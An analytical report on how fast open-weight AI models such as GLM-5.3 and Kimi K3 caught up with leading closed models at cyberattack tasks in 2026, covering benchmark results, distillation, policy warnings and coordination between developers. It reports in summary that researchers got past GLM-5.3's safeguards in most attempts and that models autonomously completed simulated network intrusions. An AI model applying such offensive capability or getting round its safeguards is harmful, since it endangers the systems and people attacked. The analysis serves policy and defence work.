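Millidge predicted in April that existing open-weight models could probably reach Mythos Preview's level of attack skill within a year if someone trained them on attacks. He thought the main obstacles were a lack of practice environments and examples, rather than model size or computing power.

Some people thought this had happened by June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 did less well in government tests, which covered more than detection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but less capable than Opus 4.8.

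The UK institute, AISI, reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short security tasks. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the result didn't predict whether they would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

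The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading models on cyber tasks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released it in July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it took full control in none of the 41 tasks on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, while the most capable models averaged 20. On the 32-step company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and no model had completed it before April.

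GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back its parameters for two weeks while it worked on safeguards.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average progress | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
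| CyScenarioBench: operations completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

Z.ai's figures come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and Anthropic's come from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference between 50 and 56 is small enough to be due to chance. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the results from the security company Irregular, which did not use identical tests for the two models.

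Millidge's prediction therefore came true for browser exploits in less than five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying an open-weight rival as dangerous, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems. The prediction has less support for long attacks across a network, because GLM-5.3 completed few of Irregular's scenarios. Matching Mythos Preview also no longer means matching the best models, since Opus 5 had already produced about twice as many full exploits as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

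GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws is harder to judge, because the model has memorized a lot of public code. In Irregular's tests on open-source software, code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The security firm A Security avoided this problem in November by planting flaws in newly built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, which matched or beat five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the firm gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, and it tested none of Anthropic's models.

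### Why GLM-5.3 improved so quickly

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This supports Millidge's view that developers didn't need a bigger base model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the government test and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own test. The testers may have used different settings, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

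It is less clear how much of the gain came from security training. Z.ai called the capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests they were a by-product. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. Z.ai also expanded its other post-training, so comparing the two GLM models doesn't isolate the effect of the security tasks.

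Some of GLM-5.3's hacking skill may have come from US models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The US NSA and two other agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Neither finding shows how much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from distillation. Filters on publicly available models should make exploits hard to copy this way, but general skill at programming and long tasks is easier to copy and also helps with hacking.

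### Does one developer's restraint make a difference?

If rivals copy the leading models, a leader that holds back also slows its followers, because they have weaker answers to learn from and no demonstration that training on attacks works. Millidge considered the Mythos Preview demonstration more dangerous than the model's parameters, since anyone could infer from the announcement that such training works. He added that the result was hardly surprising, so keeping quiet would probably have gained little time.

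If rivals develop the skill independently, one company's restraint makes much less difference. A criminal needs only one capable model, and GLM-5.3 is available whatever Anthropic and OpenAI withhold. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, depending on the technique. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

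Restricting access seems to have achieved more than withholding security training. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public during the months when no open-weight model could match it, while selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But Opus 5 learned to write exploits even though Anthropic withheld security tasks from its training. One company can therefore delay the spread of this ability, but probably by a few months at most.

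### The warnings, and what criminals have done

In June, two months before GLM-5.3 was released, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop interpreted this to mean that advanced hacking ability would be broadly available within the year, despite developers' restrictions, and noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence.

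On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told the country to expect an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from new kinds of attack. A model doesn't need to match Mythos 5 to do that, so the spread of moderately capable models may matter as much as how far ahead the best models are.

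The leading models have meanwhile moved further ahead. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the UK institute's simulated networks, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier company network, and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker. However, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

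OpenAI released Astra in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, and Z.ai and its competitors may find it harder to copy skill at long, complicated attacks than at single exploits.

Criminals were slow to benefit from the first wave of AI. Researchers studied crime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025, and Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented the findings at a London conference. Sellers offered "dark AI" models that they said they had built or retrained for crime, but these had little impact after some early enthusiasm. Many forum members tried ChatGPT and Claude instead, though most lacked the technical skill to use them effectively for crime.

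Collier also pointed out that most programming in cybercrime is the same routine work that any small startup does. According to Computer Weekly, he said that many criminals therefore don't need to get past Claude's safeguards to find it useful. Removing hacking skill from a model would do little to prevent this kind of help.

The study is a poor guide to late 2026, because it ended before any model could complete the UK institute's company network. The forum members' main problem was lack of skill, and an agent that carries out an attack by itself requires less skill from its user. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two published flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Researchers supervised it, so a novice might have needed longer or failed.

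### What defenders can do with a lead of some months

Suppose defenders get a model 120 days before attackers get an equally good one. If maintainers take 60 days to confirm and patch a flaw and users take another 30 to update, only flaws found in the first 30 days are fixed everywhere before attackers get theirs. If the whole process takes 30 days instead of 90, that window triples to 90 days.

That is a problem for programmes such as Glasswing, since maintainers are already struggling to keep up with the reports. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch. Organisations can also use the time for measures that don't depend on finding particular flaws, such as testing backups, protecting administrators' accounts and taking services off the public internet.

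Defenders keep some advantage when open-weight models catch up. Developers keep releasing stronger closed models, so vetted defenders may always have better models than attackers do. Open-weight models also help organisations that can't join a vetted programme or afford a closed model. One full attempt at the UK institute's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers pay the same low prices and can choose any target that has fallen behind on its updates.

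### Ways to coordinate

In the game, coordination is most useful when the penalty for training is between 1 and 2, because each developer then wants to abstain if it trusts the other to abstain. When the penalty is lower, trust isn't enough, and someone has to raise the penalty for both developers.

Shared testing can reduce mistaken fears about a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes results on harmful requests, made-up answers and ways past safeguards, not skill at writing exploits. Government bodies now do more of the relevant testing. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing its parameters. UK AISI also gets major US models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But a company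 can't tell from such tests whether its rival has kept a promise to abstain.

Common thresholds would avoid the question of intent, since they would apply whether a developer trained a capability on purpose or it emerged as a by-product. If every developer had to add the same safeguards at the same capability level, none would lose customers to less careful rivals. Developers currently follow different rules. OpenAI uses fixed levels, while Anthropic compares each new model with earlier ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require for their most capable security models.

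The companies would first have to agree on a test, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. The choice of test matters because a threshold based on CyberGym would put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5, while one based on complete exploits would put it well behind. Z.ai and Moonshot would also have to take part, or customers and attackers could use their models instead.

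On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated successfully on a narrower matter. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

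The two companies had little reason to publish the methods. Doing so would have endangered their own systems, which they now plan to move to safer cryptography by the middle of 2027, and would have brought neither an obvious commercial gain. In the game's terms, the penalty for publishing was probably above 2, so each company would have kept quiet without an agreement. The joint statement was still useful because it gave the public one consistent account and a reason to upgrade. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, describes it as an effort to calm fears about encryption and coordinate what the companies say about cybersecurity.

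Their secrecy may not last long. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, so a third could do the same, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". The companies agreed only to withhold findings and add safeguards, not to stop developing models that can make such discoveries. An agreement not to train models on attacks would be much harder to keep, because each company could gain customers by breaking it, and outside evaluators would have to check both companies' training records.
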